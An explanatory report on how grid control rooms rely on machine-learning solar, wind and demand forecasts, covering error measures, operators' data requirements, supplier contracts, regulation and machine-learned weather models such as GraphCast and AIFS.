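# Control-room reliance on machine-learning solar, wind and demand forecasts

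## How a control room uses forecasts

A power grid holds almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to produce as much electricity as people use at every moment. System operators keep supply and demand in balance. They include the National Energy System Operator (NESO) in Britain, AEMO in Australia and ERCOT in Texas. Their control-room engineers, called dispatchers in American usage, instruct power stations, batteries and some large consumers in real time. The engineers plan from forecasts of demand, wind output and solar output. Most of these forecasts now contain a learned model, meaning one whose parameters a computer fits to past data.

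Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and a drift from that frequency shows that supply and demand are out of balance. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes how engineers respond. They ask generators for more power when rising demand lowers the frequency, and for less when falling demand raises it. If a power station or an international cable fails suddenly, they call on reserve, which is capacity kept ready for such losses and for forecast errors. The control room can't rely on frequency alone because many power stations take hours, not seconds, to respond, so it has to act on a forecast.

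### Solar power that looks like low demand

Most solar panels in Britain are on rooftops and local networks and send the operator no live readings. In *Energy Forecasting*, Walsh (2024), NESO's forecasting manager, put this unmetered capacity at 17.2 gigawatts (GW) and metered solar at 0.3 GW. Engineers call the unmetered part embedded solar and see it mainly as a dip in demand.

Suppose that at 1pm people and businesses use 30,000 MW, embedded panels produce 10,000 MW and large wind farms produce 6,000 MW, ignoring network losses and small wind farms. Britain's official figure, National Demand, would be 20,000 MW, because NESO compiles it by adding up metered generation, as NESO's *Balancing Programme Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) explains. Net demand, which is demand minus all wind and solar, would be 14,000 MW, and controllable power stations, storage and imports would have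 to meet it. If the panels produce 1,000 MW less than forecast, both figures rise by 1,000 MW even though people and businesses use no more electricity.

The operator has only an estimate of solar output, even after the fact. Sheffield Solar, a university project, estimates the national total from about 25,000 systems, and Walsh puts the error at about 10% in either direction. When output is 10,000 MW, that is about 1,000 MW, as large as the forecast error in the example.

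### One sunny day

NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes three teams that share the work of the Electricity National Control Centre (ENCC). Each team needs the forecast for a different decision.

The demand forecasters start weeks ahead and refine their figures until about 24 hours beforehand. NESO's older tool starts from a similar past day, predicts demand at the characteristic points of the daily curve, fills in the half-hours between them and then subtracts embedded wind and solar. A newer model, which NESO added in February 2025, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It uses the last seven days of regional demand, past and forecast weather, the calendar and a national solar forecast to predict a range for demand in each half-hour up to 48 hours ahead. Both methods use a solar forecast, so errors in that forecast carry over into the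 demand forecast.

The control room uses the day-ahead forecast to schedule which slow-starting power stations need to be running and how much reserve to buy. In Britain, generators notify the operator of their planned output and follow that plan unless the control room accepts a bid or an offer to change it, according to the *Despatch Instruction Guide* (2024) from NGESO, NESO's predecessor. The control room therefore uses the forecast to check the market's plan. On this July day, the engineers want to know whether enough plant can reduce output at midday, when solar peaks, and whether enough can come back in the evening as solar fades. The weather forecasts they rely on may be old by then. NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) notes that parts of the day-ahead period are nearly 40 hours away.

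From 24 hours to four hours ahead, a strategy team works out which circuits and generators will be available. By October 2025 NESO was updating its wind and solar forecasts every hour and listed three National Demand forecasts a day. NESO uses these updates to decide whether to start a unit, stand one down or change the amount of reserve. For example, it has built separate models of its reserve needs for 8am and 11am the day before and for six hours ahead.

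The energy team handles the last four hours and carries out dispatch, which means instructing plant. It relies on the shortest forecasts, including nowcasts, which cover the next few minutes to few hours and use live observations such as satellite images of cloud. Participants in Britain's Balancing Mechanism submit prices every half-hour for raising or lowering their output, and the team picks the cheapest combination that meets the forecast. Australia's main market sets a new target for each generator every five minutes.

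### What 1,000 MW costs in options

Suppose the forecast misses a bank of cloud, and embedded solar output at 1pm is 1,000 MW lower than predicted. The engineer's options depend on when they learn of the shortfall. Suppose also that four gas units are already running, and that each can increase its output by up to 250 MW, at 10 MW a minute.

At 7am, with six hours' notice of cloud at 1pm, the engineer can still start a power station. In Northern Ireland, a unit must be able to start within 14 hours from cold, five from warm and three from hot, according to the *Demonstration of Start Up Times Test Procedure Template* from SONI, the grid operator there. A cold unit that needs the full 14 hours could not start in time, but a warm one could be started as late as 8am and a hot one as late as 10am. The engineer can therefore wait for another hourly forecast or two before committing money. Waiting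 has some value because a unit started for cloud that never comes adds to a midday surplus.

At noon, with one hour left, units with those start-up times cannot start soon enough to help. The four gas units already running can together add 1,000 MW in 25 minutes, and storage can discharge as well. This meets demand but leaves the gas units unable to increase output further, so the engineer has to find headroom elsewhere before a second problem arrives. Slow Reserve is an awkward substitute because any of it the engineer uses to cover a shortfall caused by cloud is unavailable for a breakdown. NESO's *Non-BM Reserve Business Logic* describes it as primarily for sudden losses, to bring frequency back within 0.2 hertz of normal inside 15 minutes.

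In five minutes, the gas units can add only 200 MW, so the other 800 MW must come from batteries, pumped storage and similar fast plant. NESO's Quick Reserve exists for ordinary imbalances of this sort, and its units should reach their instructed output within one minute (NESO, 2024). Quick Reserve has a service window of only 30 minutes, and the gas units need 25 of those to take over. If the control room had bought less than 800 MW of fast capacity, frequency would fall until something else responded.

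### Reading a forecast and its errors

A point forecast gives a single value for each time, such as 10,000 MW of solar at 1pm. Its error is the forecast value minus the actual value, which operators call the outturn. Four half-hours from the same imaginary day are enough to define the usual error measures.

| Time | Forecast (MW) | Outturn (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | 9,000 | 8,900 | +100 |
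| 12:00 | 9,500 | 9,600 | −100 |
| 12:30 | 10,000 | 9,800 | +200 |
| 13:00 | 10,000 | 9,000 | +1,000 |

Bias is the average of the errors. Here it is +300 MW, meaning the forecast predicted too much solar output on average. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs, and comes to 350 MW. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives about 515 MW. If the forecast had missed by exactly 350 MW every time, the MAE and RMSE would both be 350 MW. The RMSE is higher here because squaring gives more weight to large errors such as the 1pm miss, which sent the engineer looking for fast reserve.

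The choice of error measure also affects the forecast itself. Zack observes in *Getting the Maximum Value from Operational Renewable Energy Forecasts* that a user who simply asks for the best forecast usually gets one that minimises squared error. Such a forecast predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If solar output on a foggy morning is equally likely to be 2,000, 9,000 or 10,000 MW, it predicts 7,000 MW, which is not close to any of the three. A forecast that minimises absolute error would predict the middle value, 9,000 MW, which would be far too high if the fog stayed and output was only 2,000 MW.

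A probabilistic forecast shows how widely the outcome could vary, often as quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. If the 90% quantile of net demand is 16,200 MW, then demand should exceed that level about one time in ten. An engineer whose point forecast is 15,000 MW could hold 1,200 MW of extra capacity and expect to meet demand about nine times in ten, provided that the quantiles are well calibrated.

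Quantiles can mislead control-room staff when they are shown without their percentile labels. Walsh showed in 2024 that the "Max" and "Min" wind values in Britain's balancing system were the 70th and 30th percentiles of the forecast. Even with a correct forecast, the outturn would fall outside that range 60% of the time, more often than most people would expect from a maximum and a minimum. Point forecasts remain in use partly because, as Zack notes, much operating software accepts only a single value and many operating rules are based on one.

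### How learned models entered the control room

Demand forecasts were the first of the three to use machine learning. Utilities had long used regression, which predicts load as a weighted sum of things like temperature, hour and day of the week. In the 1990s they began to add neural networks. *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998) describes these without the biological vocabulary, as flexible nonlinear equations. The flexibility matters because an extra degree of heat raises demand much more on a hot day than on a mild one.

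*An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster*, from the mid-1990s, describes a system already in place at 20 American utilities, several of which ran it on-line. Separate groups of small networks modelled the weekly, daily and hourly patterns of load, and adaptive filters combined their outputs. The system adjusted its parameters as its latest errors came in. Its developers reported that it beat the packages those utilities had used before, but they were assessing their own product. By 1998, 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using the third version, according to *ANNSTLF* (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, 1998). *Neural network based short-term electric load forecasting* presents another product of the period, which ran inside the energy management system, the main software of a control centre. Some researchers were still sceptical when Hippert,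 Pedreira and Souza (2001) reviewed the field in *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*.

Forecasters later adopted boosted trees. A decision tree splits the data by simple questions, such as whether it is a weekday or whether the temperature is above 20°C. Boosting adds many small trees in turn, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019) found that gradient boosting was one of the four most common techniques for forecasting demand, along with linear regression, neural networks and ARIMA, a classical method that extrapolates from recent values.

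Wind and solar forecasts usually have two stages. Numerical weather prediction, which solves physical equations on a computer grid, supplies wind speed and sunshine, and a second model converts them to megawatts. Boosted trees suit the conversion because it is highly nonlinear. For example, a turbine's output climbs steeply with wind speed, levels off, and falls to zero when it shuts down in a storm. Deep networks, which have many layers, can also take in whole weather maps or satellite pictures. *Operational Research* (2023) dates the wave of deep learning in energy forecasting to the late 2010s. It also reports that, for electricity prices, linear models with automatic selection of inputs tend to be only slightly worse than deep networks that are much harder to fit.

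### Four degrees of reliance

Jones surveyed 33 grid operators in 18 countries around 2010 for *Strategies and Decision Support Systems for Integrating Variable Energy Resources* and concluded that wind forecast error influences operators' confidence in a forecast and how they use it. The evidence came from a questionnaire and visits to six control centres, not from measurements of what engineers did on shift. One way to compare actual use is to ask what happens to a forecast if operators take no action.

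The lowest degree of reliance is display. The forecast appears on a screen, where the engineer may or may not look at it, and it triggers no action. The prediction intervals on NESO's wind and solar dashboards are an example. NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025) describes them as an aid to situational awareness.

Consultation means that someone checks the forecast when making a decision but has to transfer its information by hand. In November 2025, NESO's use of forecasts from outside companies went no further than consultation, because staff used them only for reference and none fed into the control room's systems.

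A default input goes into the scheduling or balancing software unless a person changes it, so anyone who suspects an error has to intervene. Britain's wind forecast is probably a default input. It has fed control-room systems since November 2024, while the balancing team still decides which bids and offers to accept.

Some forecasts feed into dispatch automatically and help set a generator's target without anyone approving each value. The forecasts that Australian wind and solar farms submit for their own output work this way. On a five-minute cycle, a person can realistically exclude a bad source of forecasts but cannot review every number.

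Announcements seldom make the degree of reliance clear. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* describes its solar nowcast as live in NESO's control room, which could mean any of the four degrees. A control room can also rely on one forecast to two different degrees at once. In October 2025 NESO was building the output of its new solar model into its demand forecasting tools, so an engineer who never opens the solar display may still act on the solar forecast through the demand figure.

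## What a system operator must require before it can forecast centrally

### One forecast for the whole system

A central forecast covers all the wind and solar plants in a system operator's area. The operator either builds it or buys it from a forecasting company. Many plants also have their own forecasts. For *Survey of Variable Generation Forecasting in the West*, Porter and Rogers (2012) interviewed 11 organisations, mostly utilities and grid operators, in the western United States and Canada. One of them, Glacier Wind, ran a wind project with no customers to supply, so it used its forecast to schedule hourly sales and maintenance. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which had the most wind in its area of any organisation surveyed, left wind farms to find buyers and submit their own schedules. BPA still made a central forecast, mainly to work out how much reserve it needed.

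Adding up the plants' own forecasts would mix different weather models and update times, and generators have a financial interest in their schedules. If a wind farm's penalty for delivering too little is larger than what it loses by promising too little, it has a reason to forecast low. If twenty farms each forecast 10 MW too low, the operator would schedule 200 MW of other generation it didn't need. A central forecaster has no stake in any one farm's schedule, and can use a reading from one farm to anticipate a change at the next one downwind. But a plant's staff are the first to know when a turbine breaks. Australia's AEMO makes central forecasts but also lets plants that pass an admission test use their own in dispatch.

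Operators in the survey paid for central forecasts in different ways. California's operator, CAISO, charged wind and solar generators $0.10 per megawatt-hour, which roughly covered its forecasting costs. A 100 MW wind farm with an average output of 35 MW would have paid about $31,000 a year. Alberta's operator, AESO, also charged wind generators, at a confidential rate. BPA used money left over from an expired green-power programme.

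The benefit of a better forecast depends on what the rest of the system can do with it. Xcel Energy, a group of utilities, estimated that cutting forecast error by one percentage point was worth $830,000 a year at its Colorado company but only $175,000 at its Southwestern one. The Southwestern company had very large generators and would have scheduled them much the same way even with a perfect forecast.

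### What plants owe the forecaster

The table lists the data a central forecaster needs from a wind farm and the practice Porter and Rogers found among the ten organisations that forecast wind.

| Data | Use in the forecast | Practice in 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine location | Matches the plant to the right point in the weather model | All ten required it |
| Power curve (output at each wind speed) | Converts wind to megawatts before the plant has a record | About half required it; Xcel derived its own after three months |
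| Live output | Corrects the next few hours | Eight took it by turbine, two for the whole plant |
| Available capacity | Sets the ceiling on output | Most took it by turbine; BPA and CAISO took a plant total |
| Outages | Lowers that ceiling in advance | About half required it |
| Weather at the site | Corrects the weather model | All took wind speed and direction; all but Xcel took temperature and pressure |
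| Curtailment | Separates a lack of wind from an instruction to cut output | No common practice |

Solar plants must report sunlight measurements instead of wind speed. CAISO also asked for the temperature at the back of the panels, because panels lose efficiency as they heat up.

Operators disagreed about where to measure the wind. AESO preferred a separate mast because turbine blades disturb the readings of sensors mounted on the turbine. Xcel preferred the turbine sensors because they gave more detail across the site. Southern California Edison, a utility, wanted both, with one mast per 50 MW and calibration at least once a year.

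It was also unclear how much of this data a forecast needs. Arizona Public Service was weighing claims from forecasting companies that a plant's past output was enough. AESO's day-ahead error had stayed at about 13% of capacity, and it hoped that new weather and output readings from each site would reduce this, but it had not yet measured any improvement. Site weather readings probably help most with forecasts for the next few hours, since day-ahead forecasts depend mainly on the weather model. Outage data matters at every range, because a weather model cannot predict how many turbines will be under repair.

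Even a strict rule does not get an operator data from every plant. Xcel received data from 84% of its wind capacity and expected never to exceed 91%, because the rest came from small projects or from plants built before 2003 with incompatible equipment. For newer plants, operators made supplying data a condition of connecting to the grid. Southern California Edison could also cut the price it paid for a plant's power if the plant's data fell short.

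### How missing flags pull a forecast down

Curtailment is an instruction to produce less than the weather allows, usually because a power line is at capacity or the system has surplus power. The meter records the lower output, and a model can't distinguish curtailment from weaker wind unless the data marks the curtailed periods.

Suppose a 100 MW wind farm can produce 80 MW at a certain wind speed. Its record contains 100 hours at that speed, and in 25 of them the operator held it to 40 MW. A model that minimises squared error learns the average:

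(75 × 80 + 25 × 40) ÷ 100 = 70 MW

The next time the wind reaches that speed and no limit applies, the forecast is 10 MW too low, or 200 MW across 20 similar farms. A model that minimises absolute error would predict the median, 80 MW, but its prediction would drop to 40 MW once curtailment affected more than half of the hours. The bias is worst on windy days, when operators curtail most. It can also reinforce itself, because a forecast that is too low leads the operator to schedule too much other plant, and the resulting surplus leads to more curtailment and more misleading data.

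With a flag, the forecaster can remove the 25 hours and recover the right answer, but this may discard much of the plant's record in strong wind. The forecaster can instead replace each curtailed reading with an estimate of what the available turbines could have produced, or use a method that treats 40 MW as a minimum.

Missing outage records cause errors in both directions. A model trained on data with unreported outages underestimates what the plant can produce, while an unreported outage tomorrow makes the forecast too high. Porter and Rogers found that some models treated every turbine as available.

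The operator also has to decide how its forecast will treat curtailment. BPA asked whether each plant was running under a limit, so that it knew how output might change once the limit was lifted. Xcel forecast output without curtailment, adjusted the forecast for broken turbines, and then used its dispatch model to work out whether curtailment would be necessary. Idaho Power left curtailment out because it was rare there. That is reasonable at low levels of wind but needs checking as more wind farms connect.

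### The rules on plant data

Two months after the survey appeared, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 764, which made much of this local practice a federal rule. Bonnifield, Yaffe and colleagues (2012) described the order as more modest than FERC's first proposal, with two requirements. Transmission providers had to let customers change their schedules every 15 minutes, and new wind and solar plants had to supply weather and forced-outage data if the provider needed it for forecasting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2012) added that the data had to be site-specific, and that plants had to supply only what forecasting for their class of plant required.

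FERC's standard connection agreement for large generators requires wind and solar plants to send weather data to the system operator. Wind plants must report at least temperature, wind speed, wind direction and air pressure, and solar plants must report at least temperature, air pressure and sunshine. Each agreement sets how often the plant sends the data. This requirement gives an operator the right to ask for data, but it does not cover older plants or rooftop solar. Operators may also not receive curtailment flags unless they specify them.

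New York's operator, NYISO, wrote the requirements into its tariff, and FERC accepted the changes in 2014. ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority and sets data requirements in its own protocols. Under these, wind farms must report how many turbines are running, stopped or out of communication. The European Union's nearest counterpart is its system operation guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, which requires larger plants to supply fixed technical data, schedules, planned availability and live measurements, but leaves much of the detail to national operators.

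### Estimating output that nobody meters

Britain's embedded solar panels send NESO none of this. The operator relies instead on PV Live, an estimate by Sheffield Solar. For each area, Sheffield Solar calculates the sampled panels' output per unit of capacity and multiplies it by the area's total capacity. It then adds up the areas.

The estimate can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative, for example if cloud covers the sampled roofs but not others, or because nobody knows the exact capacity. Suppose the sampled panels are running at 60% of capacity and the records show Walsh's figure of 17,200 MW. The estimate is then 10,320 MW. If owners have installed 5% more than the records show, the actual output is 10,836 MW, and a larger sample would not reveal the missing 516 MW.

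Errors that vary at random blur the scoring of forecasts. If a forecast has a true RMSE of 600 MW and the estimate used to judge it has an independent RMSE of 500 MW, the squares add:

√(600² + 500²) ≈ 781 MW

A rival forecast with a true RMSE of 500 MW would have a measured RMSE of about 707 MW, so it would appear only 9% better when it is really 17% better. Even a perfect forecast would have a measured RMSE of 500 MW.

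A constant bias is harder to notice, because a model trained on estimates that are 5% too low will also forecast 5% too low, and will score well against them. The bias also affects the demand forecast. In the earlier example, people use 30,000 MW, embedded panels produce 10,000 MW and metered demand is 20,000 MW. If PV Live's solar estimate were 9,500 MW, the forecaster would conclude that people were using 29,500 MW. On another equally sunny day, the solar forecast would again be 9,500 MW, and subtracting it would give the correct demand of 20,000 MW because the two errors cancel. On a dull day with 2,000 MW of solar, the solar forecast would be 1,900 MW and the demand forecast 27,600 MW. True demand would be 28,000 MW, leaving the control room 400 MW short. An operator that checked its demand forecast only during a sunny spell would miss the problem.

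### What to write into the supplier's contract

A forecast must arrive before the decision it informs. CAISO wanted its day-ahead wind forecast by 5:30am on the previous day, and its hourly forecast 15 minutes after each hour and at least an hour and 45 minutes before real time. An availability target should count late deliveries as failures. For an hourly forecast, 99% availability still allows about 88 missed deliveries a year, which could all fall in one stormy week. The operator also needs to check when the supplier issued each forecast, since a broken feed may keep sending old values that look normal.

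The contract should specify what happens when a feed stops. Glacier Wind and Turlock Irrigation District both reported communication failures to Porter and Rogers. For a short break, the operator can use persistence, which assumes that current output will continue. Xcel relied entirely on persistence to forecast the next 15 minutes. For solar, whose output changes with the height of the sun, the operator can instead hold constant the ratio of actual output to clear-sky output. For a longer break, the last forecast delivered will usually be better than persistence, and an operator that blends forecasts from several suppliers can drop the one that has failed.

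The operator needs notice of model changes even when they are improvements. Suppose the solar supplier in the example above corrects its 5% bias overnight. The demand model still assumes that people use 29,500 MW. On the next sunny day it subtracts the correct 10,000 MW of solar and predicts demand of 19,500 MW, which is 500 MW too low. The operator needs to run both versions side by side for a while. It also needs the new version's forecasts for past dates so that it can retrain the models that use them.

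Accuracy guarantees varied among operators. CAISO paid an incentive when errors stayed within regional targets, and BPA judged suppliers partly on how often output stayed inside their predicted range. AESO had no accuracy requirement because it wanted experience first. That seems sensible, since a target set without a baseline can be trivial or impossible to meet. The best result Glacier Wind reported was 10% better than persistence at 75 minutes ahead.

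### Live trials and retrospective benchmarks

An operator choosing a supplier can ask candidates to forecast the coming months or to forecast a past period from archived data. In January 2022, IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, approved guidelines that cover both methods. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice* calls them the first internationally accepted guidelines for renewable power forecasting. Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner edited an earlier version of the part on trials and benchmarks, *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (2019). The experts behind the guidelines blamed poor choices of forecast on requests for the wrong kind of performance, badly designed trials and unsuitable error measures.

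In a live trial nobody knows the outcome in advance, so suppliers can't tune their models to it. A trial also shows whether forecasts arrive on time and how a supplier copes when plant data stops, which can't be tested on archived data. However, a trial can take a long time to produce good evidence. Suppose two suppliers' average daily errors differ by 5 MW, and the daily gap between them has a standard deviation of 40 MW. If the days are independent, the standard error after 90 days is 40 ÷ √90, or about 4.2 MW, so the 5 MW difference could easily be luck. After a year the standard error is about 2.1 MW, and the evidence is much better. Three months may also include only one season and very few storms.

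A retrospective benchmark can cover several years in a few weeks, but information from the future can leak in. A supplier may have trained its model on the test period, or used weather measurements that arrived hours after the forecast was due. The operator can reduce the risk by withholding the actual output and supplying only the data that existed at each issue time, but a supplier may already know some of the output from public records or from serving the same plants.

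A sensible approach is to narrow the field with a benchmark, then test the remaining candidates live, with the same plants, data and deadlines for each. Glacier Wind used free trials from forecasting companies, so it paid little in fees. An operator still has to supply the data and score the results, and a company may give a free trial more attention than a later routine contract.

### Regulators and the forecasting model

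Regulators have begun to ask where utilities use machine-learning models. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations. The first reports were due within 60 days, and WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reported that utilities must then file twice a year. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission will compare utilities' procedures with common AI governance frameworks. It listed misconfiguration, cyberattack and "functional brittleness" among the risks.

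The order defines an AI system as one that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A demand forecast used to schedule power plants fits that definition, and the regulators named predicting electricity use as an existing application. But the order is addressed to utilities, while NYISO runs the state's grid under a federal tariff, so the order covers a utility's own load forecast more clearly than NYISO's central one.

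WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reported that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel had petitioned for a similar review, covering outside suppliers and the level of human oversight of each system. The oversight question is more useful for forecasting, because an inventory alone would not distinguish a forecast merely shown on a screen from one that sets a generator's target.

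The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The recitals adopted in 2024 describe such components as directly protecting infrastructure or people but not being needed for the system to function. A control room needs demand and wind forecasts for ordinary operation, and they do not directly protect anything, so a forecast that engineers only display or consult probably falls outside this category.

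A forecast that feeds dispatch automatically is harder to classify. The Act's definition also covers a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and a large error could pass into generators' targets before anyone noticed. However, reserve and frequency controls help prevent a bad forecast from causing a blackout. Operators now have more time to settle the question, because an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the critical-infrastructure category and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

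## Using machine-learned weather models as input

### From observations to megawatts

Until recently, the weather forecasts used in wind, solar and demand forecasts all came from numerical weather prediction. Machine-learned weather models now offer an alternative. They are trained on decades of past weather and produce a forecast without solving the full physical equations.

A machine-learned weather model starts from an analysis, an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Weather centres make the analysis by combining observations with a recent physics-based forecast. The learned model turns it into a forecast for a few hours later, then uses that forecast as its next starting point. *AIFS ENS v2* describes one such model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model moves forward in six-hour steps, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, and an error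 in an early step carries into the later ones.

The energy forecaster then corrects the result for local conditions. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) uses a standard method called EMOS, which fits a straight line to past forecasts and measurements. If the line has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.8, a raw wind speed forecast of 10 metres per second (m/s) becomes 8.5 m/s. EMOS also adjusts the spread of an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather.

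The last stage converts the weather forecast to megawatts. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) reports that tree-based models improved the accuracy of day-ahead wind power forecasts by up to 33% compared with a simple power curve.

The learned weather model takes little time and energy to run compared with the physics-based one. According to Kocsis and Baran, ECMWF's learned system runs about ten times as fast as its physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Training AIFS ENS v2 took about a week on 32 graphics processors, but ECMWF trains each version only once. Producing the analysis still requires the physics-based system and the computing power it uses, and suppliers that start from the same analysis share its errors. Even so, learned forecasts reach users earlier than physics-based ones, according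 to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Engineers can use the extra time to decide whether to bring a slow-starting power station online.

### GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS

Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a graph neural network. It represents the globe as points joined by short and long links, and passes information along the links to predict how the weather will change. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) describes the version meant for real-time use, which has a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km) and forecasts in six-hour steps. Its developers trained it on ERA5 for 1979–2017, then tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016–2021. ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a single modern weather model.

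GraphCast produces a single forecast, while GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, produces an ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model that refines random noise into a plausible next state of the weather, 12 hours later. Each ensemble member comes from different noise. Google's newer WeatherNext 2 also produces ensembles, but does so by randomly varying the network itself.

ECMWF's AIFS combines a graph network with a transformer. AIFS Single, which produces one forecast, became operational on 25 February 2025. AIFS ENS, which produces 51, followed on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2026) announced version 2 on 12 May 2026, and now runs AIFS Single and AIFS ENS alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In the United States, the weather agency NOAA put a global model derived from GraphCast into operation in December 2025, along with an ensemble version.

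Energy forecasters have been slower to switch to machine-learned weather models. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) still calls numerical weather prediction the operational standard for short-term forecasts, although the sources it cites for this claim were published between 2014 and 2016.

### What to check before using one

The early learned models, designed for general weather forecasting, lack several things that an energy forecast needs. The table compares them with AIFS and with two models for energy users: SolarSeer, which predicts sunlight, and GFT-HQ, which Hydro-Québec and the company Silurian AI built for Québec's grid.

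| Model | Time step | Detail | Wind near turbine height | Sunlight at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 6 hours | About 28 km | No | No |
| GenCast | 12 hours | About 28 km | No | No |
| AIFS ENS v2 | 6 hours | About 31 km | Yes, at 100 m | Yes |
| SolarSeer | 1 hour | About 5 km, United States only | No | Yes |
| GFT-HQ | 1 hour | Individual sites in Québec | Yes | No |

Without wind at turbine height, a forecaster has to extrapolate from 10 metres. *Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?* (2026) gives a common formula, in which wind speed grows with height raised to a power α. Suppose the wind is 5 m/s at 10 metres and 7.5 m/s at 100 metres:

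α = ln(7.5 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.176

At a hub height of 140 metres, the wind speed is then 7.5 × 1.4^0.176, or about 8.0 m/s. A forecaster who had only the 10-metre wind and assumed the textbook value of one-seventh for α would get 7.3 m/s. AIFS avoids most of this error by forecasting the 100-metre wind directly.

AIFS now also forecasts sunlight. The SolarSeer paper (2025) states that no large AI model yet forecast sunlight or cloud cover. That was already out of date for cloud cover, which *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, lists among the outputs of AIFS.

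The six-hour step is still a problem. If AIFS gives values for noon and 6pm, a forecaster can use the height of the sun to estimate the hours between, but this won't show whether a bank of cloud arrives at 1pm or 4pm. A 31 km grid also blurs coasts and valleys. One remedy is a stretched grid, which has finer spacing over one region than elsewhere. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) describes how ECMWF and national weather services are building such regional models on shared software.

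Another remedy is to add detail with a second learned model, but that model needs training on the forecasts it will receive. *Apeliotes* (2026) trained such a model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The model's average errors in wind speed and direction stayed below 3% when its input was ERA5, but rose to 9.36% with forecasts from Aurora, another learned weather model. Some increase was inevitable because a forecast is less accurate than a reconstruction. The paper also attributes the increase to Aurora's biases, which the second model had not learned to correct.

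The starting data can also make published scores misleading. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) points out that some widely used GraphCast results come from forecasts that started from ERA5, which is not available in real time. An operator should ask for results from forecasts that started from an operational analysis.

Upgrades to weather models need the same care as changes to a supplier's model. AIFS starts from the IFS analysis, so a new version of the IFS alters its input even if ECMWF does not change AIFS. ECMWF plans another IFS upgrade for the second quarter of 2027. It will complete a change of file format, which ECMWF expects to be the largest near-term technical change for many users. A forecaster needs sample files in the new format, as well as past forecasts for refitting the local correction.

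### How smoothing affects wind power

Below the wind speed at which a turbine reaches full output, its power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed. This is because the energy in each kilogram of air grows with the square of its speed, and a faster wind pushes more kilograms through the rotor each second. A 100 MW wind farm that reaches full output at 12 m/s produces 57.9 MW at 10 m/s. It produces 33% more at 11 m/s (77.0 MW) and 27% less at 9 m/s (42.2 MW). A 10% error in wind speed therefore causes an error of about 30% in power.

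Training on squared error makes this worse. As in the foggy morning example, a model trained this way predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a weather front is equally likely to reach the farm just before or just after 3pm, so the wind at 3pm will be either 6 m/s or 12 m/s. The model predicts 9 m/s, and its forecast shows a gradual rise over several hours instead of a sudden jump. GraphCast and AIFS Single both use squared error as their training loss.

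A wind speed of 9 m/s corresponds to 42.2 MW, but the farm will produce either 12.5 MW or 100 MW. Those average 56.3 MW, so the forecast is about 14 MW too low on average. Across 20 similar farms, the error is about 280 MW. In stronger wind the error reverses. If the two possible speeds are 10 and 16 m/s, the average of 13 m/s corresponds to full output, while the true average output is 78.9 MW. A conversion model trained on smoothed forecasts can learn to correct some of this bias, but the engineer still can't see from its forecast that output will be either very low or very high.

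Ensemble training favours forecasts that keep both possibilities. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. With two members, it is their average distance from the outcome minus a quarter of the gap between them. If the outcome will be either 6 or 12 m/s, members at 6 and 12 m/s score 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in both cases. Two members at 9 m/s score 3, and so do members at 3 and 15 m/s, which are too far apart. ECMWF trained the first version of AIFS ENS on a variant of the CRPS and replaced it with a multi-scale score in version 2.

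The energy forecaster has to convert each ensemble member to megawatts before averaging, because averaging the wind speeds first would bring back the smoothed forecast and its bias.

### Tests on wind and sunlight

Learned models have not yet shown a consistent advantage for wind near the ground. When ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational, ECMWF reported gains of up to 25% over its physics-based ensemble, with better forecasts of the upper atmosphere and of temperature near the surface. Kocsis and Baran tested forecasts of wind at 10 metres at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. Before local correction, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every range from one to 15 days.

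Correction removed much of the difference, and most of what remained was at short range, where the physics-based forecasts were still better. The correction may have made up for AIFS's coarser grid, which is about 30 km compared with 9 km for the IFS. The test used version 1 of AIFS ENS. Results could differ for wind at 100 metres because hills and buildings affect it less.

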